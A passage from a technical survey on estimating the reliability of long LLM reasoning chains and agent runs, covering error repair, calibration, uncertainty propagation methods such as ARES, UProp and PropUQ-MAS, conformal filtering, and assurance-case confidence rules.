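Zhao uses repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises within a task, two successes in a row on the one-hour task should be more common than one success on the two-hour task, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first hour of a new attempt.

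In two releases of METR's data, Zhao found no model for which repeated attempts showed a falling hazard at 95% confidence. For the five strongest models in the older release, the attempts pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the base analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but an analysis limited to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times did so for none of them. All these results assume that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. A rising hazard might also only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than human time increases. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to settle this.

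METR's curve is reasonable for predicting success on a new task of a given length, if the task resembles METR's. But it can't show how much riskier a particular chain becomes when it runs for twice as many steps.

### Repairing errors

Models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. The simplest model of repair has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a chain that is on track goes off with probability e, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r. If xₙ is the share of chains on track after n steps, then

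xₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₙ + r(1 − xₙ)

When every chain starts on track, the solution is

xₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the share on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table shows the effect of different repair rates when e is 0.01.

| Repair rate r | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
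| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A repaired chain can support its conclusion as well as one that never went wrong, if the conclusion relies on the corrected steps rather than the abandoned ones. The probability that every needed step is correct can therefore be much higher than (1 − e)ⁿ. The guarantee for checked retries in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* is also a worst case, and a system that repairs accepted errors can do better.

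At a repair rate of 0.05, however, correcting an error takes 20 steps on average, so an error shortly before the end will probably remain uncorrected. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of such delays in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to complete tasks within 50 steps. The simulator's planner calculates how many actions remain until the goal. In their main analysis, they counted a step as an error if it increased that number.

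An agent using Qwen3.5-9B made at least one error in 201 of 512 attempts, and one using Llama-3.1-8B did so in 258 of 416. The remaining plan later returned to its pre-error length in 60% of Qwen's cases and 63% of Llama's, but only 10% and 8% of these attempts succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining steps undoing the damage. Task difficulty probably explains some of the failures too, since it makes both errors and failure more likely. The totals imply that attempts without an error succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Many of the error-free attempts that failed presumably ran out of steps without ever moving further from the goal.

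The agents' first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's attempts and a fifth of the way through Llama's. Their stated confidence gave little warning of it, averaging 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama on the mistaken action.

There is less direct evidence about repair in models that reason at length. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not make such models less accurate, but the models may have ignored the mistakes rather than corrected them. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, a small model kept about half its chance of success after its first wrong step, although some of those successes may have come from a second error or a lucky guess. Neither experiment gives a repair rate per step for a frontier model. Anyone using the two-state model therefore has to estimate r from runs of the system itself, with the same step limit it will have in use.

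### Dependence in chained questions and household tasks

Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly step errors depend on one another. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered chains of four unrelated questions, either all in one conversation or each in a separate one. The questions were grade-school math problems from GSM8K or trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each condition had 150 chains, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The prediction in the table is the average step accuracy raised to the fourth power.

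| Questions | Conversation | Steps correct | Predicted chain success | Actual chain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Shared | 78.2% | 37% | 42.0% |
| GSM8K | Separate | 79.2% | 39% | 38.0% |
| TriviaQA | Shared | 74.0% | 30% | 29.3% |
| TriviaQA | Separate | 73.0% | 28% | 28.7% |

The constant-error model fits well here, as expected, because no question relied on an earlier answer. Step errors were correlated only for the mathematics questions in a shared conversation, where the correlation was 0.09 and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. With 150 chains, the observed success rates have a standard error of about four percentage points, so even the largest difference in the table could be due to chance.

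The model's own confidence predicted chain success much less accurately. Multiplying its stated confidences gave average predictions between 65% and 91%, because it was usually more than 90% confident in each answer. Lin and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict chain success from a few summaries of the same confidences, such as their average and minimum. This lowered the expected calibration error for whole chains from 0.36–0.53 to 0.04–0.18. The regression has no term for dependence between steps, so most of the original error came from overconfidence in single steps.

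In ALFWorld each action changes the situation that the agent faces next, and dependence was stronger. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct. Difficult tasks could produce such a correlation without any error causing another, so they compared repeated attempts at the same task. The result depended heavily on what counted as a correct step:

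| A step is correct if | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The simulator allows the action | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| It makes progress towards the goal | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Llama's 0.02 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Almost every step passes the most lenient test, which leaves little variation to measure.

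Even weak dependence matters over many steps. Under the most lenient definition, the product of Qwen's step accuracies was 49% after 20 steps and 14% after 50, while the share of attempts free of errors was 62% and 27%. Both differences are in the direction that the same paper's composition formula predicts for positive dependence. The error-free shares are close to what a constant error rate would give, which is a fall from 62% at step 20 to 30% at step 50, though the comparison is rough because attempts that last 50 steps are not typical. Assuming a constant error rate when all earlier steps are correct can therefore be a fair approximation even where multiplying average step accuracies is not.

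### Calibration at checkpoints

A person supervising an agent needs to know how likely the run is to succeed while there is still time to intervene. Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents to state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. They scored these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which pairs the forecast at each step with the run's final outcome and calculates the ordinary expected calibration error over all the pairs. The metric requires only the outcome of each run, not step labels, so it also works when agents repair their errors.

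Combining all checkpoints can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent makes a forecast at the first step of each of 100 runs, giving each run a 0.6 chance of eventually succeeding, and 70 of them succeed. Half of the runs end after that step, all successfully. The agent forecasts 0.6 again for the other 50, of which 20 succeed. Over all 150 checkpoints, the average forecast is 0.6 and the average outcome is 90/150, also 0.6, so TC-ECE is zero. But the forecasts were ten percentage points too low at the first step and twenty too high at the second.

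To detect this, Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the average forecast minus the success rate separately for early and late steps. A positive difference means overconfidence. Lin and colleagues reported these differences for the two ALFWorld agents and for two agents that answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles.

| Agent and task | Early gap | Late gap |
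|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in their runs, though their confidence did not necessarily rise. On HotpotQA, Qwen's average forecast fell from 0.84 at the third step to 0.45 at the sixth, but only 13% of the runs that lasted six steps succeeded. Runs that are going well tend to end early, and the forecasts did not fall enough to account for this.

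Applying the same adjustment to the forecasts at every step lowered Qwen's TC-ECE on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028, but the sixth-step forecasts were still 41 points too high. On ALFWorld, both agents were underconfident about their individual actions throughout, while their late forecasts for the whole task were far too high.

A forecast should also be more useful than counting steps. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone and compared it with the agents' forecasts. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a checkpoint from a successful run gets a higher score than one from a failed run, so 50% is no better than guessing.

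| Agent and task | TC-ECE, forecast | TC-ECE, step count | Ranking, forecast | Ranking, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 53% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 29% | 77% |

On HotpotQA, the differences between Qwen's forecasts and the step count were too uncertain to favour either. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step count did, but were much worse calibrated. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better at both ranking and calibration, because failing agents tend to keep going until they reach the step limit. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than guessing would.

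Whether stated confidence was more useful than a step count depended on the task and the agent. The comparison is fair only if the step count uses information available at the time. A baseline that used each run's final length did better on HotpotQA, where 77% of Qwen's three-step runs succeeded, but the final length is unknown until the run ends.

### How many labelled chains a test needs

If a system completes n independent chains without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because a system with failure rate p completes all n chains with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. After 100 chains without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 chains without a failure.

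The chains tested also have to be as long as those used in practice. Suppose 300 ten-step chains all succeed, which limits their failure rate to 1%. If the conditional error rate per step is constant, 100-step chains have a reliability of at least 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. If the rate grows with depth, as Guo and colleagues found, the results from short chains don't guarantee that reliability.

When failures are common, 100 chains are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5. Calibration tests need more chains because they divide the data by confidence and by position in the chain. Only 15 of Qwen's 300 HotpotQA runs reached the sixth step. At that rate, collecting 100 forecasts at the sixth step would take about 2,000 runs.

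Small groups also make calibration look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of checkpoints at each step as their HotpotQA runs. By chance alone, its calibration error at the worst step was typically 2.2 times its TC-ECE, and sometimes five times. Researchers therefore need to compare a high error at one late step with such a simulation before concluding that the forecasts get worse. The average gap between forecast and outcome is easier to estimate from few runs than the full calibration error.

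Counting checkpoints can overstate the amount of evidence. The 954 checkpoints in Qwen's HotpotQA runs come from only 300 outcomes, and the 512 ALFWorld attempts cover only 134 different tasks. Confidence intervals should treat all the checkpoints in a run as one unit, and all the attempts at a task as one unit if the system repeats tasks.

Improving calibration takes fewer labelled chains than verifying that forecasts are calibrated at every step. On HotpotQA, adjusting the forecasts with 25 labelled chains lowered calibration error (TC-ECE) in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 lowered it in almost all of them. More labels did not make the forecasts better at distinguishing chains that would succeed from chains that would fail.

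## Algorithms that pass uncertainty from step to step

A forecast for a whole run does not show which later claims an early mistake has undermined. If the irrigation model fetched the wrong yields, the difference of averages and the interpretation are in doubt, but the lemma is not. Several algorithms use the dependency graph and a score for each step to compute an updated confidence for each later claim. The scores can come from a process reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or the model's own stated confidence.

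### How earlier errors mislead a judge

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator x, and the fraction equals 2/5. A model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, turns x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 into 5x = 9x − 20 (the 20 should be 21), and solves that equation correctly to get x = 5. The right answer is 14. Because the last step follows from the line before it, a judge that reads the whole solution may mark that step as sound.

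Judging each step separately does not help if the judge still takes all earlier claims as given. Allowing only the facts stated in the problem removes the bad premises, but then the judge has to confirm a long derivation in one jump. You and colleagues therefore let the judge use the given facts plus the earlier steps that have themselves passed. Their method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), uses random draws because the judge is often unsure whether a step passes:

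1. Include each given fact as a premise with a chosen probability, its prior.
2. Ask the judge how likely it is that the next step follows from the included premises. The judge picks one of seven answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which count as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
3. Add the step to the premises with a probability equal to that score.
4. Continue to the last step, then repeat the whole procedure many times. A step's final score is its average over the repetitions.

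### Three steps by hand

Suppose the given facts are the yields of the 40 plots, the price of wheat and the cost of the extra water, each with a prior of 1. The model writes three steps: the averages are 5.4 and 5.0, the gain is 0.4, and the new schedule pays for itself. The judge's scores in this example are invented.

The judge gives the averages 0.8. It gives the gain 1.0 if the averages are among the premises and 0.2 if it has only the raw yields. The gain's final score is therefore 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. For the third step, three combinations of premises are possible:

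| Earlier steps among the premises | Probability | Judge's score for step 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and gain | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| Gain only | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |

ARES scores the third step 0.704. A judge that took the earlier steps as given would score the three steps 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. If the first step were clearly wrong and scored 0, ARES would lower the third step's score to 0.32, while that judge would still give it 0.8.

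The 0.704 measures support for the last claim. It does not estimate chain reliability, R, because it includes repetitions in which ARES rejected an earlier step. The share of the same repetitions in which all three steps pass does estimate R. By the chain rule, that share is 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.64 here.

### What the guarantee covers

With m steps to score, ARES needs

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

repetitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is then within ε of the value that unlimited repetitions would give. For ten steps, with ε and δ both 0.1, N is 265. The number grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. ARES can also reuse the judge's verdict whenever the same premises come up again, so in practice it needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of samples.

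This guarantee covers only sampling error. If the judge never notices that the farmer chose the plots, more repetitions only estimate the wrong score more precisely. The seven-point scale adds another problem in long chains, because "very likely" counts as certainty. If steps with that rating are right 95% of the time, a chain of 20 such steps has a reliability of 0.36, but ARES gives its last step a score of 1.

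### Results on long and ordinary chains

To test ARES on propagated errors, You et al. built ClaimTrees, a set of artificial chains that apply one given rule after another. They deleted a rule from the problem but kept the step that used it, which made that step and all later ones unsound. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Giving every step the same label would score about 0.33.

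| Steps in the chain | ARES | Judge reads the whole chain | Judge takes all earlier claims as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

ClaimTrees suits ARES because the judge can check each step by looking for one rule in a list. The advantage was much smaller on more natural chains. ARES scored 0.640 on PRMBench, against 0.643 for the judge that read whole chains. On DeltaBench, a set of long model-written solutions, it scored 0.708, against 0.699 for the judge that took earlier claims as given. You et al. explain that such chains contain few propagated errors and that the labels do not always mark them.

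ARES also cannot compensate for a weak judge. When the judge was Qwen3-4B, which accepted too many steps, ARES scored 0.498 on DeltaBench, below the 0.579 of a judge restricted to the given facts. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, from 2024, and a current model may be less easily misled by earlier errors.

A judge that catches the first error has enough to reject the conclusion, so finding propagated errors matters less for R than it might appear from the table. The later scores are useful when the graph branches, because they show which claims can be kept and which need to be redone.

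### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

ARES estimates whether a claim has support. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead measure how much an agent's decisions vary when it repeats a task. Their measure is entropy, which is 0 if the agent always makes the same decision and 1 bit if two decisions are equally likely. The entropy of a decision splits into two parts:

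H(decision) = H(decision, given the earlier ones) + I(decision; earlier ones)

The first term is the decision's own uncertainty, which remains when the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the mutual information between the decision and the earlier ones, which measures the uncertainty passed on from them.

Suppose an agent looks for the trial data on the agency's website half the time and in a news archive the other half. On the website, it opens this year's table 90% of the time and last year's 10% of the time. In the archive, the percentages are reversed. Once the first decision is known, the choice of table has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Before it is known, the two tables are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. The difference, 0.53 bits, is uncertainty passed on from the first decision. If the agent always started at the website, the first decision would pass on none.

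Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible series of decisions. UProp instead samples ten complete runs by default, with ten alternative decisions at each step. It then estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the text of each earlier decision differs from the text of its alternatives. This assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. In the final formula, however, the effect of the earlier decision on the current one cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier decisions are. Two differently worded searches that lead to the same page therefore raise the estimate, even though the choice between them makes no difference.

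The output is an uncertainty score for the run, adjusted for its number of steps. Because the score is not a probability, Duan and colleagues tested only how well it ranks runs. On operating-system tasks, averaged over five models, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best single-step measure averaged over the run. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the figures were 62.8% and 59.3%. Leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered the figure for operating-system tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

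Inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the method adds a term for every earlier decision.

UProp cannot detect errors that the agent makes consistently. An agent that opens last year's table every time has no uncertainty by this measure, even though it is always wrong. The method also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same tool results, so a faulty tool adds nothing to the uncertainty score.

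### Errors passed between agents

*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again concerns the probability of error, this time in systems where several agents exchange messages. It treats each message as a point in a graph, with arrows leading to it from the messages its sender had received. Each new message becomes a new point, even when agents exchange messages repeatedly, so the graph has no loops.

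For each message v, the method needs its own uncertainty u, meaning the probability that the agent makes a new mistake. For each incoming message p it also needs the acceptance α, the probability that the agent adopts the content of p if p is wrong. The probability r that message v is wrong is then

r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) × product over incoming p of (1 − α(p) r(p))

In a single line of agents that accept everything, this gives the same result as multiplying the probabilities that each agent makes no new mistake.

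In one of the paper's cases, four painters each work 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The question is how many hours each painter worked, and the right answer is 189. Three agents answer independently and a fourth summarizes.

| Agent | Answer | Probability of error | Acceptance by the summarizer | Error passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
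| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The summarizer chose 47.25, and its own uncertainty was only 0.10. The formula raises the uncertainty to 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469, which is a much better warning.

No one knows during a run which messages are wrong, so the system asks each agent how much it relied on each message and uses the reply as α. When a message was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error 5% of the time at the lowest reported reliance and 97% at the highest. But setting every α to 1 instead of using the replies lowered the ranking score by at most 1.5 points in eight of nine comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from including upstream uncertainty rather than from weighting it by reliance.

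Liu and colleagues tested the method with teams of four agents on mathematics, programming and medical questions. Its uncertainty scores usually ranked wrong final answers above right ones more reliably than the last agent's own uncertainty did, with a median relative gain of 7%. One of the largest gains was for Qwen3-8B on the medical questions, with the agents in a line, where the ranking score rose from 0.600 to 0.791. These tests measured only ranking, so they do not show that an uncertainty score of 0.469 means a 47% chance of error.

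The formula assumes that errors from different messages are independent. In the painters case, the math and science agents both divided by four, so their errors were probably related. Without the assumption, the summarizer's probability of error could be anywhere from 0.27, the largest single doubt, to 0.565, the sum of the doubts.

Shared sources create a similar problem. Suppose one agent is wrong with probability 0.2, two others copy its result perfectly, and a fourth relies on both copies. The fourth is wrong 20% of the time, but the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. ARES avoids this double counting because it draws once per repetition whether to include the original claim, and both copies depend on that draw.

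The formula also treats any accepted error as making the final answer wrong, so agreement between agents never lowers the computed uncertainty. If three agents reach the same answer, each with a 0.1 probability of error, and a summarizer with an uncertainty of 0.05 accepts all three, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.31. If the agents worked independently, their agreement should lower the uncertainty instead.

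Two other methods combine step scores differently. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) keeps a running average of step confidences derived from token probabilities. If the new step and the previous average get equal weight, a first step at 0.1 followed by five at 0.9 ends at 0.875, so an early error that may have ruined the chain barely lowers the final score. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a correction that adjusts confidence in the final answer according to how consistent the steps are. It does not update confidence in the intermediate claims.

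### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

Conformal methods delete claims until the remaining ones should meet an error rate chosen by the user. Earlier versions judged each claim separately, so they could delete a claim that a remaining one depended on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" makes sense only if the text still contains "p² = 2q²".

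*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires every claim left in an answer after filtering to follow from the claims before it, the problem and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and a scoring rule gives each claim a risk score. The method deletes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, then every claim that relies on a deleted one.

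The researchers set the threshold using problems with labelled solutions. For each problem, they find its limit, the highest threshold up to which everything that remains is correct and supported. With 99 labelled problems and a 10% error target, they use a threshold just below the tenth-lowest limit. If the new problem is like the others, its limit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the tenth-lowest of the other limits 10% of the time.

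This guarantee holds even if the risk scores are inaccurate, because the threshold adjusts to them. However, poor scores make the method delete more correct claims. On competition mathematics problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues met a 90% target while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

The same method did much worse on a question-answering dataset in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where it kept 17% of the claims on average and deleted many answers completely. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors. The conclusion is especially likely to be deleted, because the method removes it whenever it removes a step the conclusion relies on.

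Wang and colleagues propose checking the risk while the model writes and stopping when it exceeds the threshold. The partial chains this produced led to more accurate answers in later reasoning tasks than chains pruned after completion. To stop the risk from falling again as the chain grows, they add a fixed penalty for each claim. This limits the length of any chain, however good it is. With a penalty of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.6, for example, no chain could have more than 30 claims.

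### Exchangeability in long runs

The ranking argument requires the labelled problems and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any set of results. Random draws from the same pool of problems are exchangeable. Claims within one solution can depend on each other in any way, because the argument treats each solution as a single unit.

If the system calibrates on single steps or short segments, the assumption that they are interchangeable may not hold in a long agent run. Step 80 differs from step 3 because it builds on more earlier work and, in some measured tasks, has a higher error rate. Filtering one segment also changes what the model writes next, so later segments may not resemble those used for calibration.

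Guarantees for segments do not combine well either. If ten segments are each free of errors with probability at least 0.9, their error probabilities can add up to 1, so together they guarantee nothing about the whole run.

Treating whole runs as the unit avoids these problems but requires many labelled runs. A 1% error target requires at least 99, because with fewer, the only threshold guaranteed to meet the target deletes everything. The labelled runs must also resemble future runs in length, subject and the model that produced them.

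Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average over problems. If the remaining claims are all correct for 99% of easy problems and 54% of hard ones, a mixture with 80% easy problems still meets a 90% target. Someone who uses the system only for hard problems would get 54% reliability instead of 90%.

### Judge errors and steps of known reliability

The methods differ in how they handle a faulty judge or score, and in whether they can use a better estimate for a particular step.

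| Method | Assumption about errors in the scores | Can it use a known step reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | The judge's scores are accurate probabilities | Yes, as a prior or in place of the judge's score |
| UProp | Wrong decisions vary more between samples than right ones | No |
| PropUQ-MAS | Each agent's uncertainty is accurate, and errors from different sources are independent | Yes, as the message's own uncertainty |
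| Conformal filtering | Scores can be wrong, but not more harmfully on new problems than on labelled ones | Only as a lower risk score, followed by recalibration |

ARES is the most natural fit for a chain that mixes proofs, tool results and prose. In the irrigation chain, the fetched yields could have a prior of 0.98 and the formally checked lemma a prior of 0.99. The computation would pass with probability 0.99 if the yields were included and 0 otherwise. Only the interpretation would need the judge. If the judge scored that step 0.76 with all its premises present and 0 otherwise, the result would be 0.73, which matches the chain rule.

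The ARES experiments (You et al.) did not test such a mixture, because they gave all the facts in a problem the same prior, either 0.95 or 1. When the judge gave graded scores, a prior of 1 worked better on ClaimTrees. ARES samples each fact independently according to its prior, so facts that share a source need a common earlier claim in the graph. Otherwise, two numbers from the same outdated table would pass or fail separately.

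In conformal filtering, a formal proof can make the method less likely to delete a claim, but it does not lower the guaranteed error rate. Giving proved steps a lower risk score changes the order in which the method deletes claims, so the labelled chains used for calibration must also include proved steps scored the same way. After recalibration, the user may be able to keep more of each argument at the same 10% error target.

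## Confidence in structured arguments: the assurance case methods

Engineers who certify reactors, aircraft and railway signals have long had to combine proofs, test results and expert judgment in one argument. They often write it up as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence to place in such an argument, and critics have shown where several of the calculations go wrong. Both the methods and the criticisms are useful for calculating confidence in a long chain of model reasoning.

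### Claims, evidence and sideclaims

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict way of building these arguments. An argument starts from a top claim, such as that a flight control program is safe. Each step supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims, which need support in turn, down to evidence or explicit assumptions. A step can also have a sideclaim, a condition under which the subclaims establish the parent claim. For instance, if an argument deals with a system's hazards one by one, the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete.

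Evidence enters the argument through two claims. The first states what engineers measured, for example that their tests reached a certain level of coverage. The second states what the measurement means, perhaps that the program contains no unreachable code. The step from the first to the second also has a sideclaim, because engineers have to measure coverage on the code that the machine executes, not on the source code.

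The irrigation chain has the same parts. "The program printed 0.4" reports a measurement, and "yields were 0.4 tonnes per hectare higher under the new schedule" interprets it. That interpretation depends on the sideclaim that chance decided which plots got which schedule. Like the chain, an assurance case can combine evidence from different kinds of sources, such as a formal proof that code meets its specification, the output of an analysis tool and an expert's opinion. But engineers write their sideclaims down and invite others to challenge them, whereas a model often leaves them out. A sideclaim is logically just another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because it is often the main source of remaining doubt.

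### The product and the sum of doubts

The 2024 version of Assurance 2.0 has two rules for passing confidence upwards. Write w for confidence in the sideclaim and c₁ to cₙ for confidence in the subclaims. The first rule multiplies them:

confidence in parent = w × c₁ × … × cₙ

The second adds up the doubts, and is the lower Fréchet bound again:

confidence in parent ≥ 1 − [(1 − w) + (1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

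Assessors judge each subclaim assuming the rest of the argument holds. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treated the numbers as conditional, which would make the product exact. For readers who found that assumption too strong, they offered the sum of doubts instead.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to part of an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The parent claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims, each with its own evidence and sideclaim. The numbers are illustrative.

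| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component is the parent's own sideclaim, that these activities follow one another without delay, which has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.17, which rounds to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, which exceeds 1, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 0.

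A decision-maker would want far more than that. For seven equal components to give an overall confidence of 0.95, each needs a confidence of about 0.993, whether the doubts are added or the confidences multiplied. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard for claims about future attacks, and these seven components are only a small part of a full case. To get inputs at all, they suggest using language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. This would make the numbers easier to reproduce but wouldn't remove errors the models share.

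Barrett and colleagues also mistakenly write that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims. The Fréchet bounds hold under any dependence, so a confidence of 0.9929 in each component is always enough. A confidence of 0.9927 is enough only if the components are independent or the numbers are conditional.

### Why both rules lost their authors' support

In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use, and they gave their reasons in a December 2025 report. Under both rules, the figure at the top shrinks as the argument grows and depends only on the numbers at the bottom, however the argument groups them. Removing support raises the figure. In the cyberattack example, deleting the third subclaim with its evidence and sideclaim would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.31, although the argument would no longer show that anyone takes the system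 offline.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace the problem to a difference between logic and probability. Logically, all the subclaims of a step have the same role, because all of them have to be true. But engineers add subclaims for different reasons. One subclaim may address an additional hazard, while another may provide a second line of evidence for something the argument already supports. Adding the second kind should raise confidence instead of lowering it.

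This objection is weaker for chains in which every step builds on the previous one. The chance that all the steps are correct does shrink as such a chain gets longer, and a rule that didn't reflect this would be wrong.

### Four ways subclaims can support a claim

The new method starts from the concerns about a claim, meaning the scenarios in which the claim would be false. Subclaims raise confidence in the claim by eliminating concerns, and the right formula for calculating that confidence depends on how the concerns eliminated by different subclaims overlap.

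Diverse subclaims support the same claim by different means. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives a confidence of 0.95 that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 0.90. If the doubts d are independent, they multiply:

doubt about parent = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 0.995. This is the same formula as for independent routes to one claim, and it is just as sensitive to shared errors. For two subclaims at 0.49, the formula gives 0.74, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98.

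The formula can be too generous even when the errors are independent. Confidence here means the probability of a claim given the evidence, so both figures already include how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose the claim had a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) before anyone tested or analysed the code. Testing alone multiplies the odds by 4.75 to reach 0.95, and static analysis alone multiplies them by 2.25 to reach 0.90. Together they give odds of about 43 to 1, or 0.977, which leaves a doubt of 0.023, more than four times what the formula gives. Multiplying doubts is safer for complete proofs, which either establish a claim or don't, than for evidence that only makes a claim more likely.

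The treatment of the sideclaim, by contrast, can lower confidence too much. If confidence that the two methods are diverse enough is 0.90, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 0.995 by 0.90 and get just under 0.90, which is less than testing gave alone. But if testing and analysis share faults, the tests still provide their original support. Giving the claim 0.95 in that case would raise the overall confidence to 0.99.

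Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the concerns. With vᵢ for the share of the concerns in part i, the formula is a weighted average:

confidence in parent = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ

In the published example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30%, and everything else for 10%. The confidences for these three parts are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Their average, weighted by share of risk, is 0.905, and multiplying it by the 0.99 confidence in a sideclaim lowers it to 0.896.

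Averaging the reliabilities of an argument's parts is right when only one of the parts will apply. If a farm's soil is either clay or sand, and a recommendation has a different reliability on each, its overall reliability is the average weighted by the chance of each soil. A claim that needs every part to hold shouldn't be given an average. Suppose a model proves a theorem by dividing it into three cases, and its proofs of those cases have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 of being correct. The theorem needs all three, so the chance that the whole proof is correct can't exceed 0.80, and is about 0.68 if the errors are independent.

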